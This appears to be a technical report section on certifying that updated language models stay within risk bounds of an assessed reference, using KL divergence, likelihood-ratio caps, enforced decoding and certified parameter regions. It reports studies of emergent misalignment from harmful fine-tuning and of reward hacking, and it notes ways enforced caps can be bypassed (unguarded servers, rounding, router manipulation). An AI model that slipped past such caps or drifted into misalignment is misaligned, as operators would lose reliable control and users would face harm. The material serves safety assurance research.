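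Settings can change a model's behavior even when its weights stay the same. Qwen3 models have a switch that makes them reason before answering. Turning it on raised the share of final answers that were unsafe at all four sizes tested, though the increase at the largest size was within the noise. For the version with 1.7 billion parameters, the share rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. If the operator assessed the reference model with reasoning off and runs the updated model with it on, the comparison has to include that change in setting.

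Usama and Qadir found a similar gap between types of question. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems changed only 3.4% of a small model's multiple-choice answers outside mathematics, but it changed the substance of 36.3% of its short written answers to factual questions. Anchoring on multiple-choice prompts reduced the figure for written answers only to 29.4%. Adding written-answer prompts to the anchors reduced it to 12.3%. For comparison, changing only the batch size produced a figure of 5.9%.

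The obvious way to check divergence for harmful requests is to measure it on them. *DataShield* (2026) did this for models fine-tuned on harmless examples. Models trained on the examples that damaged safety least stayed very close to the original model when asked harmful questions. Divergence on harmful requests is therefore a reasonable warning sign for known kinds of request, but the measurement covers only the requests in the test set.

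### What closeness on one task predicts about others

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, present evidence that seems to favour narrower measurements. They trained models on a new task and found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on that task's inputs, predicted how much the models forgot about other tasks. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. They also found that models forget less when trained with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning (training on fixed example answers), because reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model, even without a KL penalty.

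To test this explanation in the image experiment, the researchers found the correct labels that would move the model least and used them for supervised training. The resulting model forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, which is fairly strong evidence that the divergence matters more than the training method.

But forgetting here means a lower average score on standard benchmarks, and in Usama and Qadir's medical update, many answers changed while the average stayed about the same. Even if divergence predicts forgetting well, it is not necessarily a good constraint. When Usama and Qadir penalised divergence on the training prompts strongly enough to certify an update, the update lost much of its intended effect. Shenfeld and colleagues, like Usama and Qadir, also average divergence over the original model's outputs, which is the weaker direction for bounding rare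 harm.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL penalty as a defense against broad misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful answers and computed the penalty on the same data. They then asked general questions and new questions on the training subject.

| Harmful training data | Misaligned answers to general questions | With KL penalty | Misaligned answers on the training subject | With KL penalty |
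|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the misalignment on general questions, but misaligned answers were still more frequent than the untrained model's 0.08%. A cap of five times that rate would have allowed 0.4%, and only the model trained on code met it. (Each figure comes from a single run.) The penalty was much less effective on the training subject. The model with harmful medical training still gave misaligned answers there more than a third of the time, which an average dominated by general questions would hide.

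The penalty also prevented some harmless learning. Models trained with it scored at most 1% on arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings, compared with 30% to 38% after ordinary training. They did learn to answer questions in Faroese, so it is unclear how much the penalty would interfere with learning realistic tasks. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding that broad misalignment returns after very little further training without the penalty. A developer who uses the penalty in one update therefore cannot assume that it will protect the model in the next.

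*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found misalignment of this kind consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early avoided it in most cases while keeping over 90% of the performance on the new task. Removing harmful examples from the data does not always prevent misalignment. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own context, but models carried the behaviour into contexts where it was inappropriate. On questions of gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

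### Ways to cover more inputs

When a system enforces a likelihood-ratio cap as it generates each reply, the bound does not depend on a sample of inputs. It applies equally to an attacker's prompt, an accidental trigger and a question about a new product. This is the best available answer to the problem of averages, but the operator still has to find out how the reference behaves on those inputs. For attackers' prompts, testers need to attack the reference as hard as an attacker would attack the updated model.

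The operator can also restrict which inputs reach the model. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) notes that autonomous vehicles with limited tasks in protected environments, such as a crane in a factory or a truck in an open mine, are easier to develop and assess. A support assistant could accept an order number and a reason chosen from a list, instead of free text. If there were 50 reasons, the operator could test each one thousands of times. Customers with unusual problems would need another way to get help.

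A less drastic option is to restrict only the update. Usama and Qadir consider a router that sends inputs inside the declared region to the new model and everything else to the old one. For inputs sent to the old model, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the old evidence still applies in full, and the operator needs new evidence only for the region. Their router identified only 63% to 77% of the inputs that belonged in the region, so the system lost 10% to 25% of the intended improvement. An attacker might phrase a request so that the router sends it to the new model, and the evidence for the region would have to cover such requests too.

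The operator can correct for a known shift in traffic. If no input is more than $w$ times as common in live traffic as it was in the audit, any rate of harm or leakage is at most $w$ times the audited rate. In the repair-kit example, $w$ was about 10, and the reference's limit rose from 2 per million to 20. If there is also a cap on the likelihood ratio, the two factors multiply, so a shift of 10 and a cap of 5 allow 50 times the audited rate. The correction works best for gradual changes in the mix of familiar questions, and no finite $w$ exists for a prompt that never occurred in the audit.

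## Is the bound verified or only estimated?

A developer who claims a divergence bound may have one of four kinds of support for it, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. A penalty weight: training charged the model for departing from the reference at some stated rate.
2. A logged divergence: the training software computed a figure on the training prompts as it went along.
3. An independent estimate: somebody ran the finished model on new conversations and calculated a divergence with a confidence interval.
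4. An enforced bound: the system that serves the model blocks or reshapes any output that would exceed the limit.

### Penalties and training logs

Penalised training tries to maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The reference model has no penalty, so its combined score is its average reward. If the trained model's combined score is at least as high, its divergence is at most its gain in average reward divided by $\beta$. This limit is valid but very loose. If customers' ratings run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the gain is at most 1 and the limit is 20 nats. To lower it to 0.000008 nats, the KL bound that matches a fivefold cap for the support assistant, the operator would need a $\beta$ of 125,000.

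A KL bound that tight would also allow almost no improvement. By Pinsker's inequality, a model within 0.000008 nats of the reference can raise the average rating by at most 0.002. Capping the likelihood ratio at 5 gives the same protection against harm and is far less restrictive. With that cap, a model could always give the kind of answer that the reference gives a fifth of the time.

Newer experiments confirm that the penalty weight does not determine the result of training. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) trained the small model GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, and repeated the training five times with the same settings. When they estimated the penalty in the standard way, the reward and the divergence varied widely between runs. A less noisy estimate of the penalty gave much more consistent results.

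A training log at least contains a measurement. But that measurement is taken on the training prompts, is often averaged per token, and may use outputs from a slightly older version of the model. It may therefore reveal little about the model in use, as with Latif and colleagues' log.

### How sampled estimates work

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two large language models exactly, because it is a sum over every possible output. Developers therefore estimate it from outputs sampled from the updated model. Amini and colleagues compare several ways of doing this.

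The plain method averages $\ln(q/p)$ over the samples. It is right on average, but a single estimate can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. A popular alternative adds a correction to each sample:

$$\ln\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} + \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} - 1$$

This estimate is never negative, and the correction averages to zero in theory. However, the correction becomes enormous for an output that is likely under the reference model but very unlikely under the updated one.

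The method that Amini and colleagues recommend uses the samples only to choose which partial outputs to look at. At each position it computes the exact divergence over all possible next tokens, then adds up the results:

$$\sum_k \sum_v q(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \ln \frac{q(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<k}$ is the output before position $k$. The estimate is right on average, never negative and at least as stable as the plain one. It adds little computation because the models already produce all those probabilities.

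The estimators were tested on a version of GPT-2 trained to write positive reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 outputs per prompt. The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation.

| Estimator | One output per prompt | Ten outputs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| With the popular correction | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact at each token | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

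The popular correction made the estimate about 16 times noisier. The estimate was also 7% too low, which Amini and colleagues attribute to numerical instability. The problem came from negative reviews, which the original model often wrote and the trained model almost never did.

Even the best estimator has an error of 0.03, nearly 4,000 times the 0.000008 nats that the support assistant's operator would need to establish. Models that were closer together would give less noisy estimates, but what the sample leaves out is a more serious problem for a safety case.

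### A rare event that grows a thousandfold

Suppose the reference model leaks a customer's address in one conversation in 10 million, and an update raises this to one in 10,000. At 10 million conversations a month, the assistant goes from one leak a month to 1,000. If all other conversations keep the same probabilities relative to each other, the true KL divergence is about 0.0006 nats.

The operator samples 2,000 conversations from the updated model, and there is an 82% chance that none of them contains a leak. If none does, every conversation has the same log-ratio, so the plain estimate equals that value, about -0.0001 nats. A standard confidence interval has zero width because the samples do not vary. With real models the interval would be wider, but its width would mostly reflect harmless differences in wording.

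If the sample included one leak, the estimate would be about 0.0034 nats, nearly six times too high. The estimator is right on average only because a few large overestimates offset the many samples that miss the divergence.

The exact-at-each-token method helps in some cases because it covers next tokens that the sample does not contain. If a leak begins with one unusual word after an ordinary greeting, the method counts the change even if no sampled output contains a leak. But the change adds only about 0.0006 nats to a total that also includes every harmless change in wording. The method would also probably miss a leak that both models reach only through several unlikely steps, if the models differ only at the last step.

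A larger sample does not solve the problem in general. After $n$ conversations, the operator can say with 95% confidence that any particular kind of output missing from the sample has a probability below about $3/n$ under the updated model. The sample does not show how unlikely that output was under the reference, where its probability might have been one in a billion or one in a trillion. The ratio $R$ of the updated probability to the reference probability therefore has no upper limit. The KL divergence has no upper limit either, because an output with probability $3/n$ and ratio $R$ contributes $(3/n)\ln R$ to it.

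A known cap on the ratio limits how much unseen outputs can add to the KL divergence. If the operator knew that no conversation's log-ratio exceeded 100 nats, unseen outputs with a total probability of $3/n$ could add at most $300/n$ nats, where $n$ is the number of sampled conversations. Keeping that below 0.000008 nats would take more than 37.5 million conversations, whereas testing the updated model directly for harm takes 300,000 harmless ones. If the operator knew instead that the ratio never exceeded 5, the event bound would follow without estimating the KL divergence.

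A sampled estimate can still refute a claimed bound, even though it cannot establish one.

### Rejecting whole replies

VALID, the method from Emde and colleagues for keeping a chatbot to one subject, checks each reply before releasing it. A general model $L$ drafts a reply $y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$. A small guide model $G$, trained only on text about the permitted subject, assigns the reply a probability without seeing the prompt. The system releases the reply if

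$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

where $k$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. Otherwise the system drafts another reply, and after $T$ failed attempts it declines to answer. For the resulting system $M$, every reply satisfies

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

In one attempt, the system can release $y$ only if $L$ drafts it, which happens with probability $L(y \mid x)$. If $y$ passes the test, that probability is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$, and if it fails, the system never releases it. Over $T$ attempts, the chance of releasing $y$ is therefore at most $T \cdot 2^{kN} G(y)$. This bound does not depend on the prompt, so an attacker cannot raise it by changing the wording.

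VALID's fixed number of attempts simplifies its bound, which only needs the factor $T$. In the similar method from Vyas and colleagues, the system redraws until it accepts something, so the bound depends on how often it accepts.

Emde and colleagues tested the bound on Shakespeare's plays, computing news and medical questions. With thresholds that rejected 10% of legitimate text, the bound on the probability of producing an off-topic sample was below one in 10 billion for at least 95% of those samples in every subject. In the medical experiment, the bound for the median off-topic answer was 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that the general model gave it on an ordinary prompt. Short answers had weaker bounds because the guide model's low token probabilities are multiplied over fewer tokens.

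A medical threshold of 5.35 best separated the two kinds of answer, rejecting 99% of the off-topic answers and 1% of the medical ones. By the formula, this threshold allows a 100-token answer to be up to $2^{535}$ (about $10^{161}$) times as likely as under the guide. The certificate can still be strong if the guide gives off-topic text a low enough probability. For example, if the guide typically gives each token a probability of one in 256, the limit for 100 tokens is $2^{535-800}$, or about $10^{-80}$. Lowering the threshold would tighten the certificate but reject more legitimate answers.

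For the support assistant, a factor of $10^{161}$ is useless, because most of its harmful replies would be on topic.

The operator could adapt the procedure by using the reference model as the guide and showing it the prompt. The system would draft one reply with the updated model, release it if the updated model was no more than $c$ times as likely as the reference to produce it, and otherwise send a fixed apology. No reply except the apology could then be more than $c$ times as likely as under the reference. The bound would again depend on the prompt, so the operator would also need to know how the reference behaves on that prompt. But the system would enforce this likelihood-ratio bound without an estimate of the divergence.

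### Spending a budget token by token

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) enforces a limit while the system writes. The paper concerns copyright, and pairs a powerful "risky" model, which may have memorised protected books, with a "safe" model trained only on openly licensed text. In a reference argument, the updated model would take the risky model's role and the reference model would take the safe model's.

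At each token, the system works as follows:

1. Both models compute probabilities for every possible next token.
2. The system works out how much of its divergence budget is available.
3. If the risky model's KL divergence from the safe one fits within that amount, the system uses the risky model's probabilities.
4. If not, it blends the two sets of probabilities until the divergence exactly uses up the amount available.
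5. It draws a token and deducts the divergence of the distribution it used.

With $q$ for the risky model and $p$ for the safe one, the blend is a weighted geometric mean:

$$p^*(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(v)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}\, q(v)^{1/(1+\lambda)}$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A larger $\lambda$ moves the blend towards the safe model, and a short numerical search finds the value that fits the budget. The resulting blend is the closest distribution to the risky model within that budget. Because KL divergences add up along a sequence, limits on the individual tokens give a limit on the whole output.

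Unused budget carries over. If the allowance is 1.5 nats per token and the first token uses 0.2, the second has 2.8 available. If the prompt looks memorised, the system also subtracts a "prefix debt", calculated from the average of the five largest log-ratios among the prompt's tokens. A debt of 6 nats would make the first four tokens come from the safe model alone. The debt helps because copying tends to start early in a reply.

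He et al. tested six pairs of models. In one pair, the risky model was Llama 3.1 70B and the safe model had 1.8 billion parameters. Among settings that removed at least 75% of the measurable difference in copying between the two models, the best scores were 0.53 for factual accuracy and 4.02 out of 5 for fluency. The risky model alone scored 0.52 and 4.04, and the safe model alone scored 0.09 and 3.02. The system ran about 1.1 times slower than the risky model alone.

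#### What the budgets guarantee

The results are impressive, but the certificate accounts for little of the protection. He and colleagues tested budgets from 0.1 to 20 nats per token on outputs of up to 200 tokens, so the total for a full-length output ranged from 20 to 4,000 nats. They describe 1.5 nats per token, or 300 in total, as a representative setting.

The table compares what such totals permit as KL limits and as likelihood-ratio caps of the same size, for two kinds of event. The first is harm that the reference causes at a rate of 2 per million. The second is word-for-word reproduction of a 200-token passage. The safe model typically gives each token in the passage a probability of 5%, or about $10^{-260}$ for the whole passage. The first row uses the budget that a fivefold cap would require, which He and colleagues did not test.

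| Nats per token | Total nats | Harm, KL limit | Harm, ratio cap | Copying, KL limit | Copying, ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 1.6 | 15% | 10 per million | 0.3% | under $10^{-259}$ |
| 0.1 | 20 | no limit | no limit | 3.4% | under $10^{-251}$ |
| 1.5 | 300 | no limit | no limit | 50% | about $10^{-130}$ |
| 20 | 4,000 | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

At the representative setting, the KL certificate would allow the system to copy the passage half the time. The system copied far less in experiments with these models and prompts, but the certificate does not guarantee that. The certificate also does not limit how often an assistant causes a harm that the reference causes twice in a million conversations. Even the smallest budget tested would let an event with a probability of one in 485 million become certain.

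One example shows how little a large divergence budget rules out. While staying within a budget of 15 nats per token, the system continued the opening of Donna Tartt's novel *The Goldfinch* with more than a dozen words of the original text.

#### The version with a ratio cap

He and colleagues also derive a version that caps the likelihood ratio. If $b$ is the budget for the current token, the system uses

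$$p^*(v) = \min\left(a\,q(v),\; e^{b}\,p(v)\right)$$

and chooses the number $a$ so that the probabilities sum to one. The cap therefore holds exactly, whereas in Conformal Policy Control the system clips first and rescales afterwards, which loosens the cap. The logarithms of the caps add up over the output, just as KL budgets do.

This version gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency than the KL version, but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy. He and colleagues prefer KL for copyright because courts look at overall similarity, not at whether one token was too likely. For a safety case about rare harm, the capped version is clearly better. The table shows that it lowers the limit on copying from 50% to a negligible level for the same 300 nats. To be useful to the support assistant's operator, it would need a budget about one-twelfth of the smallest one they tested.

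### The effect of length

A per-token limit that looks strict can still permit almost anything over a long output, because the allowed increases compound. For example, a cap of 0.01 nats on every token's log-ratio lets each token become at most about 1% likelier than under the reference.

| Output length in tokens | Largest total factor | Limit on harm if the reference rate is 2 per million | Cap per token for a total factor of 5 |
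|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 5.4 per million | 0.016 nats |
| 500 | 148 | 297 per million | 0.0032 nats |
| 1,000 | 22,026 | 4.4% | 0.0016 nats |
| 10,000 | about $3 \times 10^{43}$ | none | 0.00016 nats |

At this reference rate, the bound no longer limits harm after about 1,300 tokens. If 0.01 nats is the average KL divergence per token rather than a cap, the total over 1,000 tokens is 10 nats, which permits harm in about 80% of outputs.

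If the limit is per token, a user can raise the total just by continuing the conversation. A safety case should therefore state the total over the whole event it counts as harmful, and the maximum length the system allows. The operator could avoid the problem by fixing the total, for example by giving each conversation 1.6 nats of log-ratio and having the reference model write everything after that runs out.

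Models that reason before answering make the problem worse. An answer of 100 tokens may follow 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, and the system can compute the ratio only for the two together. The ratio for the answer alone might be much smaller, but finding it would mean adding up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could have led to that answer.

### Certifying a region of parameters

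A developer can also guarantee that an updated model meets a requirement without measuring divergence. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region around the current model's parameters in which every model meets a stated requirement, such as at least 90% accuracy on an earlier task. The developer can then train on any data with any method. If the new parameters fall outside the region, the developer moves them to a nearby point inside it.

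In the main version, the region is a box that sets a lower and upper limit for each parameter. For each test example, the method carries these ranges through the network layer by layer to find the worst output that any model in the box could produce. This takes at most about four times as long as running the network once. An optimiser enlarges the box while trying to keep the worst-case result acceptable, and a final check confirms that the requirement holds.

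This approach has two advantages over a divergence bound. The developer can directly require what they care about, such as high accuracy on the earlier task, and an update may then change the model's outputs a great deal as long as it meets that requirement. A single certificate also covers every later update that stays in the region, so the developer need not compare each version with the reference.

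Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues obtained useful guarantees on small image classifiers. For hate speech detection and sentiment classification, they trained and certified only a single layer on top of embeddings (numerical summaries of text) from large commercial models. The ranges become looser as a network gets deeper, which can leave the early layers with almost no freedom to change. Certifying a full language model that generates free text would be much harder.

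The largest region is not always the most useful one. In one experiment with handwritten digits, accuracy on a new task was 20% when the method made the region as large as it could. Accuracy rose to 73% when the method used a small sample of data from the new task to identify which parameters would need to change.

The guarantee also depends on a sample of inputs, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues are careful to include a margin for this. For a requirement scored from 0 to 1, $N$ test examples and 95% confidence, the margin is

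$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 examples, the margin is about 4 percentage points, which is acceptable for an accuracy requirement. For a harm rate limit of 10 per million, the operator would need 15 billion examples just to reduce the margin to the size of the limit. If the operator fixed the region first and then tested it on new conversations, the $3/n$ rule could replace this formula, and 300,000 conversations would be enough. But the method would have to prove each of those conversations harmless for every model in the region. The result would still be an average over one mix of inputs and would not protect against an attacker's prompt.

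### What enforcement leaves open

An enforced bound holds only if the system runs as designed, so the operator has to show that it does. A load balancer might send some traffic to a server without the cap, or an engineer might load the wrong checkpoint as the reference. If one conversation in 1,000 bypassed the cap, the proof would not rule out harm in all of those conversations, or 1,000 per million. This worst case stays below one per million only if fewer than one conversation in a million bypasses the cap. Software can check whether the cap was active from complete logs, which is much easier than recognising harm.

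A bound proven for a model's original probabilities may also not hold once sampling settings change them. Many systems adjust the probabilities before drawing a token, for example by lowering the "temperature" to favour likely words. He and colleagues apply their bound after these adjustments, so it covers the distribution the system draws from. An operator who did the same would have to measure the reference risk under the same settings.

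Rounding is a subtler problem, because a ratio that the operator computed with the training software might not hold for the model that customers use. Training and serving software may round differently, and the same server may round differently depending on how many requests it processes together. Language models often run in bfloat16, a compact number format that can store a score between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. Rounding can therefore change a token's score by up to about 0.06 nats, which is about 40 times the allowance per token in a 1,000-token reply with a fivefold cap.

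The best remedy is probably to compute both models' probabilities on the same server for each request and use them to enforce the cap. The cap then holds relative to the reference as that server runs it. The assessment of the reference's risk should use the same software and hardware under similar loads, so that it includes the same rounding.

The bound covers only the assistant's own output. If a separate model translates the replies into French and turns "do not open the casing" into "open the casing", the bound on the English reply gives no protection. Tools cause fewer difficulties if they respond to the same commands in the same way for both models, because their behaviour then cancels out of the likelihood ratio. That behaviour no longer cancels if somebody replaces one of the tools, such as the refund system.

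Enforcing the bound also costs money and makes the system less useful. The system in He et al. was fast because the safe model was tiny. An updated assistant is usually the same size as its reference, so running both would roughly double the computation per token. The operator would also have to keep the old model in service for as long as the safety argument relied on it.

The usefulness lost to the cap depends on how far the update moved the model. Suppose an update averages 1.5 nats per reply and the log-ratios follow a bell curve. A system that rejected every reply above a fivefold cap would discard nearly half of the updated model's replies. Keeping ten replies within a combined factor of 5 would require a cap of 1.17 per reply, and the system would then discard about 78%. It would discard fewer if it randomly accepted some replies above the cap, with a probability that falls as the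 excess grows. Emde and colleagues mention a rule of this kind, which would give the same bound as VALID.

A cap can block correct knowledge that the reference lacks. He and colleagues found that tight budgets suppressed correct facts about little-known people, because the safe model had never learned them. Their system's biography of the South Korean singer IU gave her birthplace as Los Angeles with a budget of 0.5 nats per token, and as Seoul with a budget of 1. A support assistant would have the same difficulty with a product launched after the reference was trained. If the reference gives the correct model number a probability of one in 10,000, a fivefold cap limits the updated assistant to one in 2,000, however well it has learned the number. The operator could put the product's details in the prompt for both models, which would let the reference give the right answer too.

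## Does the bound survive repeated updates?

A company that ships a version every five hours has to decide whether to compare each one with the version that the assessors examined (a fixed reference) or with the version just before it (a moving reference). If the fiftieth version is within a factor of 5 of the fixed reference, the event bound applies to it as it did to the first. If each version is close only to its predecessor, the operator still has to work out how far the fiftieth is from the version whose risk was measured.

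### How small steps add up

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation*, a paper on robot control, give a simple example of how far that can be. Suppose a policy draws its output from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and every update moves the centre by $v$ in the same direction. The KL divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their centres. If $\pi_k$ is the policy after $k$ updates, then

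$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1} \,\|\, \pi_k) = \frac{v^2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_K \,\|\, \pi_0) = \frac{K^2 v^2}{2}$$

With $v = 0.1$, each update moves the policy by 0.005 nats. After 100 updates in the same direction, the centre has moved by 10 standard deviations and the policy is 50 nats from where it started, a hundred times the sum of the individual divergences. The total would be only about 0.5 nats if the updates went in unrelated directions, but updates trained on the same reward may well keep moving the policy in the same direction.

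For two small steps, the example is close to the worst case among bell curves. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* that two small steps of $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ nats can produce a total divergence of at most about $(\sqrt{\epsilon_1} + \sqrt{\epsilon_2})^2$, which is four times one step if the steps are equal. Larger steps can exceed this limit, and two steps of 1 nat can produce a total of 8.1 nats.

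Rare harms from a language model can build up even less visibly than changes in a bell curve. Suppose ten updates in a row each double the support assistant's rate of harm, from one conversation in a million to about one in 1,000, and change nothing else. The largest divergence between consecutive versions is about 0.0002 nats, while the final version's divergence from the original is about 0.006 nats. An alarm set at 0.001 nats would go off at the eighth update if the operator compared each version with the original, but would never go off if the operator compared each version with the one before.

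Likelihood-ratio caps multiply across updates. If each update can make an output at most 10% more likely, 50 updates can make it up to $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, times as likely. The table assumes a reference risk of 2 per million.

| Updates | KL from the start (0.005 nats each, same direction) | Largest ratio from the start (10% each) | Limit on harm under that ratio | Cap per update for a total factor of 5 |
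|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 1.1 | 2.2 per million | 5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 per million | 1.17 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 117 | 235 per million | 1.03 |
| 100 | 50 | 13,781 | 2.8% | 1.016 |

With a 10% cap per update and an update every five hours, the operator could no longer guarantee that the total change stays within a factor of 5 after the 17th update, about three and a half days in.

### Adding up changed decisions

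Counts of changed decisions accumulate more slowly. Usama and Qadir, who measured how often updates change answers outside a declared region of inputs, also prove a limit for a whole sequence. Let $\ell_t$ be the share of all traffic on which update $t$ changes an answer outside its own region. After $T$ updates, the share of traffic that lies outside every declared region and gets a different answer from the original model's is at most

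$$\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_T$$

If the first and last models answer a question differently, at least one update changed the answer. If the question is also outside every region, that change counts as a leak. The limit is exact when the leaks affect different questions, all outside every region, and no later update reverses a leak. At 5% per update, the limit reaches 100% after about 20 updates and becomes meaningless.

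Usama and Qadir tested this by applying their medical, legal, policy and false-fact updates one after another to the same model. (They mixed some true facts into the last one.) The table shows how much of the traffic outside all four regions had changed by the end.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed after four ordinary updates | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Changed after four anchored updates | 4.3% | 5.8% |
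| Certified limit for the anchored sequence, adding the four steps | 12.0% | 17.6% |
| Certified limit for the anchored sequence, comparing last with first | 5.2% | 6.8% |

When the updates were applied to Qwen in a different order, the change peaked at 56.3% without anchoring and stayed at or below 4.1% with it. Anchoring also weakened the false-fact update. The sequences were not repeated on the traffic held back for final checks.

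In the last two rows, adding up the steps gave a limit more than twice as high as comparing the final model directly with the original, so an operator who still has the original should use it as a fixed reference. Both limits leave out every region that any update declared. These four regions made up about 41% of the test traffic, and a long series of updates could eventually declare most of it.

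#### Sharing out the chance of error

Each certificate has some chance of being wrong, and these chances accumulate too. If 50 updates were each just over the limit and each had an independent 5% chance of passing anyway, at least one would pass 92% of the time. Usama and Qadir keep the total at $\alpha$ by allowing update $t$ an error of

$$\alpha_t = \frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2 t^2}$$

These allowances add up to at most $\alpha$ however long the sequence runs. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the first update gets about 3% and the fiftieth about 0.001%. The minimum number of samples grows much more slowly than the allowance shrinks. To certify a leak rate below 5%, any valid method needs at least 69 samples for the first update and 221 for the fiftieth, even if it finds no changes.

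The operator can reuse an audit set for several updates as long as nobody used it to train or choose any of the models. Once the operator releases whichever candidate passes, the next model depends on the audit results, and the guarantee no longer holds. To restore it, the operator can either audit each update on fresh traffic or allow for every possible history of releases. With four candidates per update and the choice of keeping the old model, the second option means dividing $\alpha_t$ by $5^t$, which raises the minimum for the fiftieth update from 221 samples to about 1,800.

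Fresh data is harder to get when experts have to label it. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) presents a procedure for reusing test data when updating medical software. The procedure tells the developer only whether each version passed, which limits what the developer can learn about the test set. The possible histories of passes and failures still form a tree, with 1,023 tests for ten updates. Dividing the error allowance equally among these tests would reject many good updates, so the procedure carries an approved version's allowance over to later versions and accounts for how similar successive versions are. In their experiments, it kept errors under control and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods.

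### When the fixed reference holds the model back

A fixed reference stops the bound from growing with each update, but it becomes more restrictive as the model learns. Suppose the assistant's replies drifted as in the bell-curve example, and the system rejected every reply that was more than five times as likely under the updated model as under the original. It would discard about 13% of the updated model's replies after 10 updates and more than 98% after 50. The safety argument would still hold, but customers would rarely receive an answer from the updated model.

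Developers have run into a milder version of this in training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA on long training runs with a small reasoning model, found that the KL penalty could dominate the training objective and shrink the updates. The team replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model when progress stalled or validation scores fell. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that replaces the reference on a regular schedule.

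Weakening the penalty seems to work less well than resetting the reference. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a penalty for diverging from the original model that shrank at each stage worked better than a constant one, but worse than resets. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the model near the region where the reward model was reliable in the previous stage.

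*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, instead recommends keeping the reference fixed when it is supposed to preserve the base model's abilities, and either strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier. It describes runs in which the reward rose steadily while scores on held-out tests fell, typically between steps 100 and 300, as the model kept moving further from the base.

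A developer can use a moving reference to keep training stable and a fixed one for the safety case. Confusing the two is dangerous because the divergence in the training log is zero just after the moving reference is reset, even though the model is as far from the assessed version as it was before.

### Approving updates against a moving standard

Medical regulators know this problem from drug trials, where it is called "bio-creep". Each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, so after several approvals the current drug may be much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same risk for software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They considered rules that allow an update to be slightly worse on some measures, within a set margin, if it is better on at least one.

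One example is ContaCT, which looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans and detected 87% of them in its original evaluation. Suppose an update were acceptable if it lowered detection by no more than one percentage point and slightly reduced false alarms. If the manufacturer compared each version with the one before, ten acceptable updates could lower detection to 77%. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this, but a later version could then lose any improvement made since the original. In simulations, gradual deterioration occurred regularly under simple policies that did not control the accumulated chance of error. Two policies that did control it limited deterioration and still allowed most of the good updates.

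According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's regulator does not allow medical devices to keep learning while in use. A manufacturer that retrains a device on new data must compare it with the last registered version. A statistically significant difference in performance makes the change "major" and requires a new submission. Because the reference stays fixed between registrations, small changes cannot accumulate without limit. However, a small test will often miss a real difference, so a manufacturer with less evidence could find it easier to treat a change as minor.

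### Measuring a new reference

Re-baselining means replacing the assessed reference with a newer version. The new reference's risk must be measured separately, because multiplying the old figure by the cap would use up the whole allowance. A version that causes harm in 8 conversations per million is within the support assistant's limit of 10, but using it as the reference would limit the cap to 1.25.

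To keep a cap of 5, the operator again needs about 1.5 million harmless conversations, or four and a half days of traffic. A version in service for five hours handles only about 69,000, enough to support a limit of 43 per million. The operator therefore cannot re-baseline at every release and has to keep one version unchanged while it collects the evidence. If it re-baselined every month at 95% confidence, the chance of accepting at least one unsuitable reference in a year could reach 46%. Keeping that chance to 5% would take about 2.7 million harmless conversations per reference, or roughly eight days of traffic.

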